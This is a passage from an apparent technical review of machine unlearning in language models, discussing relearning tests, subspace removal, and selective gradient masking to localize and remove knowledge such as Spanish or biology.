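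Xiao and colleagues then tried to restrict unlearning to the weaker directions. They unlearned a set of cybersecurity questions, retrained the model on 80% of them and tested it on the other 20%. The base method here, MLP Breaking, trains the MLP outputs to become perpendicular to their original values:

| Accuracy (%) | After unlearning | After relearning | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
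| Original model | 57.6 | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| Strong directions removed from the loss | 26.0 | 52.0 | 60.4 |
| Strong directions removed from the gradients | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| Strong directions removed from both | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

The paper's new method, removing the strong directions from the loss, helped only a little by itself. An existing technique that removes them from the gradients accounted for most of the improvement. The combination still kept accuracy fairly close to the 25% expected from guessing, while reducing general knowledge very little. *RepSelect* (2026) makes a related argument for weight updates. It shows that fine-tuning on the forgotten topic mostly changes the strongest directions, so it disturbs an unlearning edit less if the edit avoids them.

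Shared-subspace removal may have the same problem. UNLEARN keeps only the strongest directions of each task's matrix, and the directions common to several languages may be among those the model's activations use most. If so, further training could rebuild the response quickly. But Xiao and colleagues studied methods that train the model to forget, not methods that delete directions from its weights, so recovery might not be as fast here.

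Fast relearning is also ambiguous, because the model may be learning the facts again from the new examples or regaining access to facts it still contains. Testing on facts left out of the retraining helps to separate the two. This works especially well for TOFU, because one invented author's birthplace gives no clue to another's. If retraining on some of the forgotten authors restored answers about the others, beyond what the same retraining does for a model never trained on any of them, the removal must have left those facts in the model.

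### Separating knowledge during training

Another approach is to make the model store a capability in a known place from the start. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested this by removing Spanish from a small bilingual model. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on short children's stories in English and Spanish, and reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer for Spanish. Their method, selective gradient masking, works as follows:

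1. When the text is labelled as Spanish, the model uses all its weights to process it, but only the reserved weights in its layers change.
2. When the text is labelled as English, the reserved weights are off, so the model learns to manage without them.
3. When the text has no label, training proceeds normally.
4. After training, set the reserved weights to zero.

With perfect labels, this removed Spanish almost as well as never training on Spanish. It also worked when many labels were missing. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, had no label. After removal, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the "leakage" was about 0.7%. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and was lower in larger models. Unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed the reserved weights anyway, apparently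 because the model already used them for Spanish.

Removing the reserved weights takes away Spanish and leaves English largely intact, much as removing a Spanish residual should. But Shilov and colleagues created that separation, so their result does not show that ordinary training produces one. They also removed a whole language rather than one fact in that language. They did not try to remove a fact from every language, which would presumably mean labeling text about it in all of them and sending that text to the same reserved weights.

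The relearning test used a different model, with 254 million parameters, from which biology learned from English Wikipedia had been removed. Further training took 350 steps to restore the model's original performance on biology, compared with 50 steps after removal with RMU. A model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment also needed 350 steps, so by this measure relearning was about as slow as learning biology for the first time. The test was not run on the bilingual model, so it is unknown whether Spanish would return as slowly.

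The method needs about 5–6% more computing to reach the same general performance. It also requires the developer to know what to remove before training, so it can't be used for most requests to delete a person's details from an existing model. Shilov and colleagues measured only how well their models predicted text, and they warn that the results may not hold at much larger scales.

Researchers have since begun to address both limits. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses a related method on models with up to 32 billion parameters, though it separates behaviour learned in fine-tuning rather than knowledge from pretraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) presents a method meant to move hazardous knowledge in an already trained model into removable "experts", separate blocks of weights that the model uses selectively. Masking gradients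 keeps new material out of the original experts but does not remove the knowledge already stored there, so the method needs further training to remove it. Once a multilingual model has learned a fact, separating that fact from the model's other knowledge therefore remains as much of a problem as it is for UNLEARN.
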